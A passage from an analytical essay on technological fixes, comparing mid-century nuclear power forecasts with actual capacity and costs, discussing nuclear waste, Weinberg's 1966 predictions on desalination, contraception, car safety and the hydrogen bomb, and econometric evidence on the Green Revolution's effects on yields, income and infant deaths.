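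Even fusion would probably not have made the prediction come true. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) collects published cost projections for fusion plants, and those for one small design run from about $7,200 to $16,300 per kilowatt of capacity. Somebody has to pay for that even if the fuel is free. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland made the same objection to Strauss in the 1950s, calling the phrase "a myth" because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill.

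Strauss also predicted the end of great famines, faster and safer travel and much longer lives, and the Atlantic Council (2018) judged that much of this had come true. His worst forecast was about nuclear power, the industry he oversaw. But he told the writers that he was speaking for himself and not for the AEC, and few people in the industry believed that forecast, so the official forecasts are a fairer test of expert opinion.

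### Capacity forecast and capacity built

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, collects the main official forecasts of the mid-1970s, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The forecasts give capacity in gigawatts (GW), each roughly the output of one large reactor. At the end of 2000, the world had 438 nuclear plants with a total capacity of 351 GW, according to the IAEA. The United States had 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

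| Forecast for 2000 | Year made | Capacity forecast (GW) | Multiple of actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, United States | 1974 | 850–1,400 | 9–14 |
| AEC, world | 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 7–11 |
| IAEA, world, most likely | 1974 | 3,600 | 10 |
| IAEA, world, maximum | 1974 | 5,300 | 15 |
| IAEA, world | 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 3–5 |

Even the AEC's lowest forecast for the world was seven times too high. By 1980 the IAEA had cut its forecast for 2000 by more than half, but it was still at least three times too high.

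The forecasters knew about most of the obstacles. Goodman and Krymm discussed financing, licensing, safety and public attitudes, and remarked that the outlook for nuclear power depended on "the optimism of the forecaster" and on the date of the forecast. They illustrated this with forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, which rose from 40 GW in the forecast made in 1962 to 151 GW in the one made in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in the one made in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the oldest forecast came closest, although the later ones could draw on up to 12 more years of experience with reactors.

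Part of the error came from forecasts of energy demand. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000, because they did not account for the later oil shocks or the gains in efficiency that followed. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, reports a similar error in France, where planners in 1973 expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2000 and it used 430.

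The IAEA expected its forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be about 40 per cent of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,500 GW, 40 per cent of which is 1,400 GW. Overestimating demand therefore inflated the forecast by a factor of roughly 2.6, and expecting utilities to choose reactors far more often than they did inflated it by a further factor of roughly four.

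Nuclear capacity has barely grown since 2000. At the end of 2025, the world had 413 reactors with a capacity of 377 GW (Hunt 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*). Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 16 per cent in 2000 to 8.4 per cent in 2025. Forecasts are rising again, and the IAEA has raised its own six years in a row. For 2060 it projects 696 GW in its low case and 1,284 GW in its high case, which is little more than a third of what it once thought likely for 2000.

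Some of the reasons for the new optimism are familiar. The forecasts of 1974 followed a quadrupling of the oil price, which made nuclear fuel look cheap. The International Energy Agency has now raised its forecast mainly because of the war in the Middle East, according to *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (World Nuclear News, 2026). A newer reason is AI data centres' demand for electricity, which the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, cited in a speech reported in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (Lederer, 2026).

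### What reactors cost to build

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its builders finished it in one night and so paid no interest. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that between the 1960s and the 2000s this cost rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. In China it had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since.

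The French rise may be larger than that. Liu and colleagues say in a correction to their chart that they used a low estimate of about $4 per watt for Flamanville 3, a reactor in Normandy, and that French state auditors have since put the cost above $10. South Korea's cost record resembles China's. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculates in *Can America Build Nuclear Again* that the overnight cost of Korean reactors fell by about 40 per cent from the first to the most recent, despite a partial rebound.

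Flamanville 3 and the two reactors China built at Taishan are all EPRs, a large French-German design, so comparing their costs holds the technology nearly constant. *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023) lists the Taishan pair at $3,200 per kilowatt, less than a third of the auditors' figure for Flamanville 3. Wages and exchange rates account for some of the difference, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading too much into direct comparisons between countries. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap this large to the reactor design.

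The Chinese figures come from public sources about state-owned companies, and not everyone trusts such data. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), a study of why large projects go wrong, excludes China for lack of valid and reliable data. Construction times are easier to check from outside. Liu and colleagues report that China typically builds a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. This speed makes lower costs plausible even if the exact figures are wrong.

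### Fear and regulation, or cost and management

Amodei blames regulation and misplaced fear for nuclear power's disappointing record. Evidence on American construction costs partly supports him. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites an older finding that 72 per cent of the rise in these costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings. Most of the rise was linked to accountability requirements, including regulatory reviews, inspections, testing and written procedures. Liu and colleagues add that American costs rose especially fast after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and name stricter regulation as one of several causes.

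The timing fits less well. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and by the time of the accident new orders had almost stopped. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, and interest rates were high. Indirect costs are also an imperfect measure of regulation, because a late or badly planned project needs more supervision and engineering hours whatever the regulator does.

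France fits Amodei's explanation less well. A state-owned utility built the French reactors with steady government support, and local opponents had few ways to stop it, but costs still rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase partly to a decision around the 1980s to move from a proven American design to a national one, which disrupted standardisation.

The rival explanation concerns how companies build reactors. *Four Ways to Scale Up* uses the term "negative learning" for projects in which experience mainly teaches the builders that the work is harder than they had thought. It reports this pattern in nuclear programmes in six countries, including Japan, Canada and India, and concludes that large reactors are poorly suited to scaling up. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) is more hopeful. It argues that costs fall when the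 same companies build the same plant repeatedly, ideally on one site, because suppliers and workers learn. Countries that build a few reactors and then stop for decades lose that benefit. American firms that returned to reactor building in 2013 lacked expertise and equipment.

Financing makes every other problem worse. The table shows the cost, including interest, of a plant with an overnight cost of 100 if the builder spends the money evenly during construction.

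| Interest rate | Years to build | Cost on completion | Yearly repayment over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 108 | 4.7 |
| 3% | 10 | 116 | 5.0 |
| 7% | 5 | 119 | 8.9 |
| 7% | 10 | 143 | 10.7 |

The two plants are physically identical, but the slow, expensively financed one costs its customers more than twice as much each year as the fast, cheaply financed one. Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* lists the state support that Chinese developers receive, including cheap capital, tax rebates and long-term contracts for their electricity.

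As AEI argues, comparing countries can rule out the idea that rising costs are built into the technology, because South Korea and China avoided them. It can also rule out public fear as a necessary cause, because France had less organised resistance than the United States and its costs still rose. It can't show how much regulation, management and finance each contributed. China has stable rules, repeated designs, local suppliers, cheap loans and little room for protest all at once, and there are too few countries to isolate the effect of each.

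China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, but its nuclear costs stayed level. This suggests that builders can afford to meet demanding rules if they know them in advance, and that changing the rules during construction does more to raise costs. Yet low costs have not made nuclear power dominant even in China, where it supplies only about 5 per cent of electricity.

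On either explanation, the reactors worked, and the problems were in approving, financing and building them. A better reactor design from an AI would address only part of the cost. An AI that planned construction, checked welds and prepared safety documents could address more of it, because much of the increase in American costs came from that kind of work. Regulators would still have to be willing to rely on the AI's checks, and lenders would still have to be willing to wait to be repaid.

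### Lives saved

Nuclear power has been useful even though it fell short of the forecasts. The World Nuclear Association (2026), an industry body, reports a record output of 2,702 TWh in 2025 and estimates that nuclear power has avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1970. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mostly from air pollution.

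Kharecha and Hansen compared nuclear power with a case in which fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, had generated the same electricity. They used a European estimate of about 29 deaths for each TWh from coal. At that rate, nuclear output in 2025 alone would have prevented about 77,000 deaths. The true rate could be about four times higher or lower, and the result also depends on the assumption that the replacement would have been coal. Their figure for emissions avoided up to 2009, 64 billion tonnes, is well above the nuclear industry's figure up to 2025, probably because the industry assumes the replacement would have been cleaner.

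Nuclear accidents have killed far fewer people. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and the World Health Organization expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Other estimates are in the tens of thousands, still a small fraction of the deaths prevented. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

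Nuclear power's good safety record is the best evidence for what Amodei calls "misplaced fear". People were more afraid of reactors than of coal smoke, though coal smoke killed many more people. However, that record comes from reactors that regulators inspected, so it can't show that lighter regulation would have been as safe.

### The Faustian bargain

By 1972 Weinberg had become more worried about the institutions that nuclear power needs. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", published in *Science*, he wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. In return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. Reactors need expert operators for as long as anyone uses them, and some of the waste stays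 dangerous for many thousands of years. Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making.

Weinberg was optimistic about technological fixes, but he also criticised reactor safety in public. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) reports that he lost his post at Oak Ridge in 1973 because of this criticism. He later proposed grouping reactors in guarded "nuclear parks" far from cities, with a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists to look after them. He also regretted having done little about nuclear waste at the laboratory.

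Waste is a good test of the bargain because engineers in several countries settled on much the same remedy, burying it in deep, stable rock. If the rock and the containers contain the waste, nobody has to guard the site after it closes. Deep burial is a technological fix for the part of the bargain that requires longevity. But a country first has to agree on a site and pay for it over several decades.

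In 1983 Finland's government set a timetable for nuclear waste disposal, with a site to be chosen by 2000 and disposal to start in 2020. The municipality of Eurajoki, which already had reactors and could have vetoed the plan, accepted the repository in 2000, and parliament approved it the next year. The companies that produced the waste paid into a fund for its disposal. Their jointly owned firm, Posiva, dug tunnels more than 400 metres down and began trial runs without real waste in 2024. The project was several years late, a modest delay for a 40-year plan.

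In the United States, Congress promised in 1982 that the federal government would start taking the utilities' waste by 1998. In 1987 it told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no power reactors and little influence in Congress at the time. Congress overrode Nevada's objection in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion on it. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain at reactor sites, and taxpayers have paid the utilities billions of dollars in damages.

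Geology explains little of this difference. Yucca Mountain had scientific critics, but a dispute over its geology would not have stopped the United States from examining other sites. Finland asked a community that already had reactors and could refuse, while Congress imposed the repository on Nevada, which did not want it. Finland also had far less waste and only a few companies to organise, so other countries may not find its success easy to repeat.

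The need for vigilance is harder to remove through engineering. War disrupted the institutions around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, less than 40 years after it began operating. The plant opened in the 1980s under the Soviet government, and Russian forces seized it in 2022. In October 2026, according to Lederer, Grossi described it as "in a precarious position", with frequent power cuts and limited diesel for its back-up generators. The power cuts matter because reactors need electricity for cooling even when they are shut down.

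### The rest of Weinberg's list

Weinberg's essay of 1966 contains five other predictions that later events allow anyone to score, besides a remark about computers in schools.

| Device and problem | Did the device work? | Did the problem shrink? | What else was needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear desalination for dry coasts | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, but mainly through reverse osmosis | Customers able to pay; long-term contracts |
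| Desalination for peace over the Jordan | Yes, decades later | Partly | A treaty; governments willing to trade |
| Intra-uterine device for India's births | Yes, but many women had it removed | Yes, but mostly by other means | Follow-up care; schooling; other contraceptives |
| Safer cars for road deaths | Yes | Yes | Safety standards; seat-belt laws; safer roads |
| Hydrogen bomb for war | Yes | Perhaps between great powers, not elsewhere | Secure weapons; communication; treaties; luck |

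**Desalination.** Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge plants producing both electricity and fresh water would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He expected them to sell water at municipal prices at first, and "eventually" at less than ten cents per thousand gallons, which would be cheap enough for farming.

Weinberg (1966) explained his reasoning about nuclear desalination in an April lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* Separating a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least three kilowatt-hours. At 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour from a very large reactor, that energy would cost about half a cent. Los Angeles was paying 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons, which left about 19 cents for equipment, delivery and wasted energy. Weinberg relied on a colleague's argument that a big enough plant would bring equipment costs within that budget.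 He thought the first plant would probably serve Los Angeles and supply water at 22 cents per thousand gallons.

A thousand US gallons is 3.8 cubic metres, and prices have risen about tenfold since 1966. Weinberg's price for farmers, ten cents per thousand gallons, is therefore about $0.27 per cubic metre in today's money, and his price for cities, 22 cents, is about $0.60. The cheapest large plants in Israel and the Gulf now sell desalinated water for $0.40 to $0.50 per cubic metre. Plants in the best locations have therefore reached his price for cities, some decades late, but not his price for farmers.

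Reactors contributed little to cheap desalination. The Los Angeles project collapsed in 1968 as its estimated cost rose, and the Johnston article records only small nuclear desalting facilities in the Soviet Union, Japan and India. The cheap plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force sea water through a membrane that holds back the salt. This takes about three kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, much less energy than distillation, and factories can mass-produce the membranes. Weinberg was right that technology could make sea water drinkable at a bearable price, but he expected that technology to be nuclear-powered distillation.

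Desalinated water is not cheap everywhere. The largest desalination plant in southern California, at Carlsbad near San Diego, opened in 2015 with a third of the capacity that Weinberg expected for Los Angeles. Its water costs more than $2 per cubic metre. The Israeli and Gulf plants have cheap energy, and governments there guarantee to buy the water for decades, which lowers the cost of borrowing.

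Weinberg later expanded the idea into industrial and farming complexes built around reactors. Richard Meier, a planner who generally shared Weinberg's optimism, objected that earlier projects of this kind had been "dismal failures" because their designers neglected laws, customs, education and marketing. Nobody built the complexes, so Meier's objection remains untested.

**Water and peace.** In the mid-1960s Israel was carrying water from the Jordan south, and several Arab states were trying to divert the river's sources before they reached Israel. Weinberg reasoned that the Arab states would be less set on destroying Israel's project if Israel had a desalination plant in reserve. No such plant existed when war broke out in 1967. Israel and Jordan negotiated peace in 1994, while water was still scarce, and agreed on detailed terms for sharing it. Israel opened its first very large desalination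 plant 11 years later.

Desalination has since made further agreements easier. Israel now gets most of its household water from the sea and sells more to Jordan than the treaty requires. In 2021 the two countries and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to exchange Jordanian solar power for desalinated Israeli water. Jordan refused to sign the final agreement in November 2023, after the war in Gaza began. Cheaper water had reduced what each side would lose by cooperating, but it did not resolve the larger disputes between the governments.

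In the lecture, Weinberg reported that India was providing five million intra-uterine devices a year and hoped to reduce annual births from 20 million to 13 million. If a woman without contraception gave birth about every three years, preventing seven million births a year would require 21 million users at a time. Even if no woman had her device removed, India would have needed more than four years to fit that many at five million a year.

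Indian clinics never fitted a million IUDs in any year of the 1960s, and the number soon fell. Many women had bleeding or pain, few had a doctor to go back to, and rumours spread. Weinberg had praised the IUD because a woman has to decide on it only once, but women in pain had to keep deciding whether to leave it in. The government turned increasingly to sterilisation, and in 1976–77 it sterilised more than eight million people, many under coercion.

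Indian women did eventually have fewer children, averaging nearly six each in 1966 and about two today. Longer schooling for girls, lower child mortality and later marriage all contributed. About 2 per cent of married women use the intra-uterine device, and far more couples rely on female sterilisation. Because the population grew so much, India still has about 23 million births a year, and the annual total never came near 13 million.

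**Safer cars** are the clearest success on the list. In 1966, about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and the rate is now about 1.2. The US road safety agency estimated that safety technology in vehicles saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts.

Seat belts only partly fit Weinberg's definition, because drivers have to change their behaviour and put them on. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. Use rose to around 90 per cent after states passed seat belt laws and the police enforced them. Manufacturers fitted safety equipment mostly because a 1966 law let the government require it. Britain has similar cars, but its road deaths per person are less than a quarter of the American figure. Britons drive less, and their speed limits, road design and drink-driving rules also help.

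**The hydrogen bomb.** Weinberg argued in the lecture that a leader who ordered a nuclear attack would have perhaps a 50 per cent chance of causing his own death. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War. If the bomb is responsible for this restraint, it has prevented more deaths than anything else on Weinberg's list.

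The long peace is weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 45 per cent. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it differed clearly from the normal variation in the past. Fear of the bomb may have kept the peace, but so may trade, alliances and memories of two world wars, and we have no world without the bomb for comparison.

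Governments also did a great deal to reduce the danger that nuclear weapons posed to the countries that had them. They hid missiles in submarines so that neither side could win by striking first, set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and negotiated arms limits with inspections. Weinberg proposed civil defence to steady the peace, but the United States never built it on the scale he wanted.

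Smaller wars continued throughout. Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent it from invading Ukraine in 2022, and they may have made the invasion safer for Russia, since other powers were afraid to intervene directly. Lederer reports that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and that Grossi had worrying reports that more countries were discussing nuclear weapons of their own. Each time another country acquires them, one more government has to behave carefully for the fix to last.

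Weinberg's list can't provide a success rate for technological fixes. He ran a nuclear laboratory, wanted work for it, and chose the examples to persuade an audience. Johnston found other examples in Weinberg's letters that would change the score. In 1967 Weinberg cited cigarette filters as an easier remedy than persuading people to give up smoking, but filters did little or nothing to make smoking safer. The same year he suggested a wall between North and South Vietnam, then dropped the idea after consulting colleagues. But two of his sociologist critics readily agreed that the polio vaccine was a sensible fix, and adding vaccines would make the record look much better. The score also depends on when the list is judged. In 1986, at the end of Weinberg's twenty years, desalination would have counted as a failure almost everywhere outside the Gulf.

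## Econometric studies of the Green Revolution

Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through poor countries from the mid-1960s. Comparing a forecast with the outcome does not show this. Some economists credit the new seeds with large gains in income and with saving millions of infants. Several historians of India reply that water, fertiliser and good prices caused much of the improvement.

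### The seeds and what they needed

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes their heads of grain so heavy that the stems fall over. Breeders solved this by crossing them with dwarf varieties from East Asia. The new plants had short, stiff stems that stayed upright, and they put more of their energy into grain.

Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist, bred the wheat in Mexico with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and took seeds to India in 1963. The rice came from the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, founded in 1960. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that the institute's breeders averaged over 2,500 crosses a year in the early years, while India's national rice programme had been making a few dozen. Foundations and aid agencies paid for this work partly to prevent hunger and partly because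 the United States feared revolutions in the Asian and Latin American countryside. The research centres gave the seeds away, and farmers could replant part of the harvest or sell it to neighbours. By 1977–78 the new wheat covered about two-thirds of the wheat area in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

The seeds produced much more only as part of a package that included fertiliser. Fertiliser does little in dry soil, so farmers needed reliable irrigation. They had to buy the fertiliser months before the harvest, and most had to borrow to do so. If all their neighbours grew more, the price of grain could collapse, so they wanted a guaranteed price. They also needed someone to explain the new planting dates and doses, a service known as agricultural extension.

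India's government supplied much of this. It subsidised fertiliser and credit, employed extension workers, and in 1965 set up the Food Corporation of India to buy grain at guaranteed prices. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argues that India's aim was to end its dependence on American food. According to The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, the first regions to benefit, Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh in northern India, already had canals, improved seeds and many farmers who owned their land.

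### Isolating the effect of the seeds

Countries that took up the new seeds quickly may also have had better governments, which would have made them richer anyway. Gollin and colleagues therefore base their estimate on when an international centre first released a high-yielding variety of each crop and on the mix of crops each country already grew, since a government could hardly influence either at the time.

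They first compare crops within each of 90 developing countries. Improved wheat arrived in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, lentils in 1980 and cassava in 1984, while breeders largely ignored nine minor crops, including quinoa and buckwheat. They remove the effect of anything that raised or lowered all of a country's yields in the same year, such as a drought or the spread of tractors, and then check whether each crop's yield rose relative to the others after its improved varieties were released. There was no such trend before the release. Ten years afterwards, a crop's yield was on average 9 per cent higher relative to the others, and after 40 years it was 75 per cent higher. Only wheat, rice and maize can have contributed to the 40-year figure, because the data end in 2010.

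Gollin and colleagues then use these results to predict each country's yield gains. Relative yields rose by about 1.3 per cent a year for cereals and 0.9 per cent for roots and tubers. If wheat made up 80 per cent of a country's food crops by value in the early 1960s, and nobody improved its other crops, the new varieties would have raised its average yields by about 64 per cent by 2010. In a country equally dependent on cassava, the gain would have been about 21 per cent under the same assumption. They then test whether countries with larger predicted gains became richer, expecting a stronger effect where more people worked on farms.

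Gollin and colleagues estimate that the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 per cent in the average country by 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17 per cent lower in that year, a loss of $1,273 a person, or $392 in today's least developed countries. Without any Green Revolution, income per head would have been about half its actual level. They do not put much weight on that last figure, because someone else would probably have bred similar seeds eventually.

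The Green Revolution slowed population growth, although Hardin might have expected more food to lead to more people. Fewer infants and adults died, but birth rates fell by more, so delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have added 223 million people by 2010. Food crops also took up less land than they would have without it.

The estimate for income assumes that countries growing wheat, rice and maize would otherwise have developed at the same pace as the rest. Incomes in the two groups followed similar trends before 1965, which supports this assumption. But many of the rice growers are in East Asia, where land reform, schooling and export industries also contributed to growth after 1965, and these may explain part of the gap. The release dates also fit China poorly. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, a 2025 study, notes that most of China's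 high-yielding varieties emerged in the 1970s and 1980s, helped by the state's own investment in research. Cheap grain from countries with the new seeds may also have lowered world prices and hurt farmers elsewhere, in which case comparing the two groups would exaggerate the gain to the world as a whole.

A rival study, *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries* (Moscona 2019), found no evidence that the Green Revolution raised national income on average. It used soil and climate to predict how much each place could gain by switching from traditional farming to modern varieties. Indian districts with more to gain did better in farming, but their towns and factories grew more slowly. Across countries, the Green Revolution seems to have helped the quarter least open to trade and harmed more open ones, possibly because open countries specialised in farming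 and so missed the gains that manufacturers make by learning from experience.

Moscona criticised the 2018 version of *Two Blades of Grass* for relying on countries' actual adoption of the seeds, which might reflect how well they were doing anyway. The 2021 version answers that objection by using the seeds' release dates instead. Moscona also objected that countries with different crops may have been on different paths, and the redesign addresses this only to the extent that trends before 1965 can rule it out. The two studies also reach opposite conclusions about whether better harvests moved workers out of farming or into it. The rise in yields is therefore much better established than the 17 per cent gain in income.

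### Infant deaths

Evidence on health comes from comparisons within countries. Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, studied about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in the villages of 37 developing countries. Nobody had recorded which seeds each village used, so they estimated the use of modern varieties from maps of the crops grown in squares about 10 kilometres across. They multiplied each crop's share of the land by the national share of that crop planted with modern varieties. Northern Nigeria, for example, had low estimates for decades because its farmers grew a lot of millet, and improved millet came late.

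Von der Goltz and colleagues compared villages in the same country and year, which removes the effect of anything that changed nationwide, such as a vaccination campaign. Where modern crop varieties covered an extra 17 per cent of cropland, 1.3 fewer infants in every 100 died before their first birthday. They estimate that by 2000 the varieties and the technologies that came with them were preventing three to six million infant deaths a year.

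Several checks support the result. The effect disappeared among urban families, most of whom did not farm. When the researchers randomly reassigned the estimates of seed use among villages in the same country, they almost never found an effect as large. Infants with poor or illiterate mothers benefited more than others. But the effect was smaller and less certain when they compared only siblings, and some of their figures for malnutrition are too large to believe. They estimate that a ten-point rise in the use of modern varieties cut severe stunting by six or seven percentage points, when only 18 per cent of children were severely stunted.

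The size of the effect is uncertain too. Estimates by von der Goltz and colleagues imply that if modern varieties spread from none of a country's cropland to half of it, 33 to 38 fewer infants per 1,000 would die. A separate study of India implies 15 fewer. Even the Indian figure, applied to the whole developing world in 2000, would mean about two million fewer deaths in a year. Farmers usually adopted fertiliser and irrigation along with the seeds, so all these figures measure the combined effect.

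### Seeds, water and prices in India

In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone rejects both parts of the familiar story that India was close to mass famine in the mid-1960s and that Borlaug's wheat saved it. He argues that India imported wheat because its government had favoured heavy industry and accepted cheap American grain to feed urban workers, which undercut Indian farmers. The drought of 1965–67 then made the shortage look permanent. When the rains returned, wheat production boomed, largely because the government was paying more for the crop.

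Other crops did worse. *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), a repost of Stone's work by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reports that growth in the output of all food grains slowed from 2.8 to 1.9 per cent a year during the Green Revolution, and growth in rice from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent. Stone concludes that the seeds may have added no food, and puts the number of lives they saved at "like zero".

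Stone draws partly on two doctoral theses from 2015. Kapil Subramanian's thesis emphasises irrigation, especially the private tube wells that farmers drilled in large numbers, often with subsidised loans. Marci Baranski's examines Borlaug's idea of "wide adaptation", breeding one variety to do well in many places. In practice, this favoured places with plenty of water and fertiliser. *Left Behind by the Green Revolution*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Baranski's later book, reports her argument that the policy benefited larger farmers at the expense of small ones. An essay from IDS, a British development institute, argues that groundwater, chemicals and government purchasing mattered at least as much as the seeds.

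Stone's growth rates are weaker evidence than they look, because relying on them means assuming that India's earlier agricultural growth could have continued. Part of that growth came from ploughing more land. Another essay from IDS says that the expansion of cropland slowed sharply from the early 1960s, and that most of India was running out of extra land. The area under cultivation has barely changed since the early 1970s, but the grain harvest has roughly tripled. Without new land, yields had to grow much faster to keep up growth of 1.9 per cent a year.

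According to the same essay, using large doses of fertiliser was unprofitable with traditional seeds and unreliable water, which helps explain why nobody can give the new seeds an exact share of the credit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field yields 1 tonne with old seeds and no fertiliser, 1.2 tonnes with fertiliser alone, 1.1 with new seeds alone, and 2.5 with both. Used together, the seeds and fertiliser add 1.5 tonnes, but their separate effects total only 0.3. The remaining 1.2 tonnes depend on having both, so a historian could credit them to either. Stone calculates that Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser for each tonne of food in 1965 and 44 in 1980. He treats this increase as evidence against the seeds, but fertiliser use per tonne would also rise if the seeds made fertiliser worth buying.

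If governments subsidised water and fertiliser mainly for wheat and rice, and began at about the time the new seeds arrived, *Two Blades of Grass* would wrongly credit the seeds with the effect of the subsidies. That could explain some of the gain in cereals. The study's results for lentils and cassava offer a partial test, because those crops had no comparable programme of price support. Their yields also began to pull ahead after breeders released improved varieties in the 1980s, and subsidies are a poor explanation for that. Their gains were smaller than those in cereals, as one would expect if both the seeds and the subsidies mattered.

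Stone is probably right that the seeds did not prevent a famine that would have killed hundreds of millions. But his count of lives saved leaves out infants who, without the seeds, would have died in years without famine, and the evidence on infant deaths suggests there were many.

### Why Africa came later

Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa had planted modern varieties on about 30 per cent of their cropland by 2010, compared with about 60 per cent in South Asia. Part of the reason was a lack of suitable seeds. Much of the region grows cassava, sorghum, millet and yams, which scientists in rich countries had hardly studied, so breeders had little to start from. Improved millet and sorghum appeared only in 1982 and 1983, and improved yams in 1990. The international centres had also tried early on to save time by importing varieties from Asia and Latin America, many of which did not suit African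 soils, pests and rainfall. Adoption sped up once breeders had better varieties to offer. Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence suggesting that it rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades combined.

Sub-Saharan Africa also lacked the rest of the Green Revolution package. Farmers irrigate only around 5 per cent of the region's cropland, compared with roughly 40 per cent in Asia. Bad roads make fertiliser expensive on inland farms and reduce what farmers receive for their grain. Many countries had only a few plant scientists, although soils and climates vary so much that each area needs its own varieties. Von der Goltz and colleagues found that modern varieties reduced infant deaths by less than a third as much in sub-Saharan Africa as in their sample overall, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. If the region reached South Asia's level of adoption, they would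 expect 6 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births if the African effect held, and 20 fewer if the average effect did. They suggest that missing inputs might keep the reduction closer to 6.

The Rockefeller and Gates foundations set up the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) in 2006 to fill some of these gaps. AGRA trained plant breeders, supported seed companies and village shops, and encouraged governments to subsidise fertiliser. It aimed to double the yields and incomes of millions of farming households by 2020. Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, calculated in 2020 that yields of staple crops in AGRA's 13 main countries had risen by only 18 per cent in 12 years, while the number of undernourished people had risen by about 30 per cent. AGRA objected that national figures cannot show the effect of its projects, which is true, since droughts, wars and population growth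 also affect them. But an evaluation that the Gates Foundation commissioned from the research firm Mathematica found mixed results for yields and concluded that AGRA had missed its main goal for incomes and food security.

AGRA had raised only about a billion dollars by then, for more than a dozen countries, so its record is weak evidence of what the full package could do. Ethiopia's government spent much more on rural roads and extension workers, and its cereal yields more than doubled between 2000 and 2020, according to official statistics. Stone regards Ethiopia as a warning because it has no fertiliser factories and spent about $1 billion on fertiliser imports in a single year, and many farmers still ran short.

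Public support may not need to be permanent. In a randomised trial in Mozambique, Michael Carter, Rachid Laajaj and Dean Yang found that subsidising seeds and fertiliser for a single season led farmers to use more of both in later seasons, and their neighbours to copy them. A subsidy of this kind pays for learning, which farmers need to do only once, but it cannot make up for a lack of roads.

### Food production and access to food

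A country can grow enough food while some of its people starve. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose their means of getting food, whether by growing it, buying it or receiving it from the state. He called these means entitlements.

Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 1.5 and 3 million people, according to Virginia Tech's *Revisiting the Impacts of the Green Revolution in India*. Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Military spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than rural wages, so farm labourers and fishers could no longer afford it, while the government arranged cheap food for many workers in Calcutta. Critics reply that the harvest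 figures were unreliable and that a fungus had destroyed more of the rice than Sen allowed. But even if the shortage was larger, incomes and official decisions determined who went hungry.

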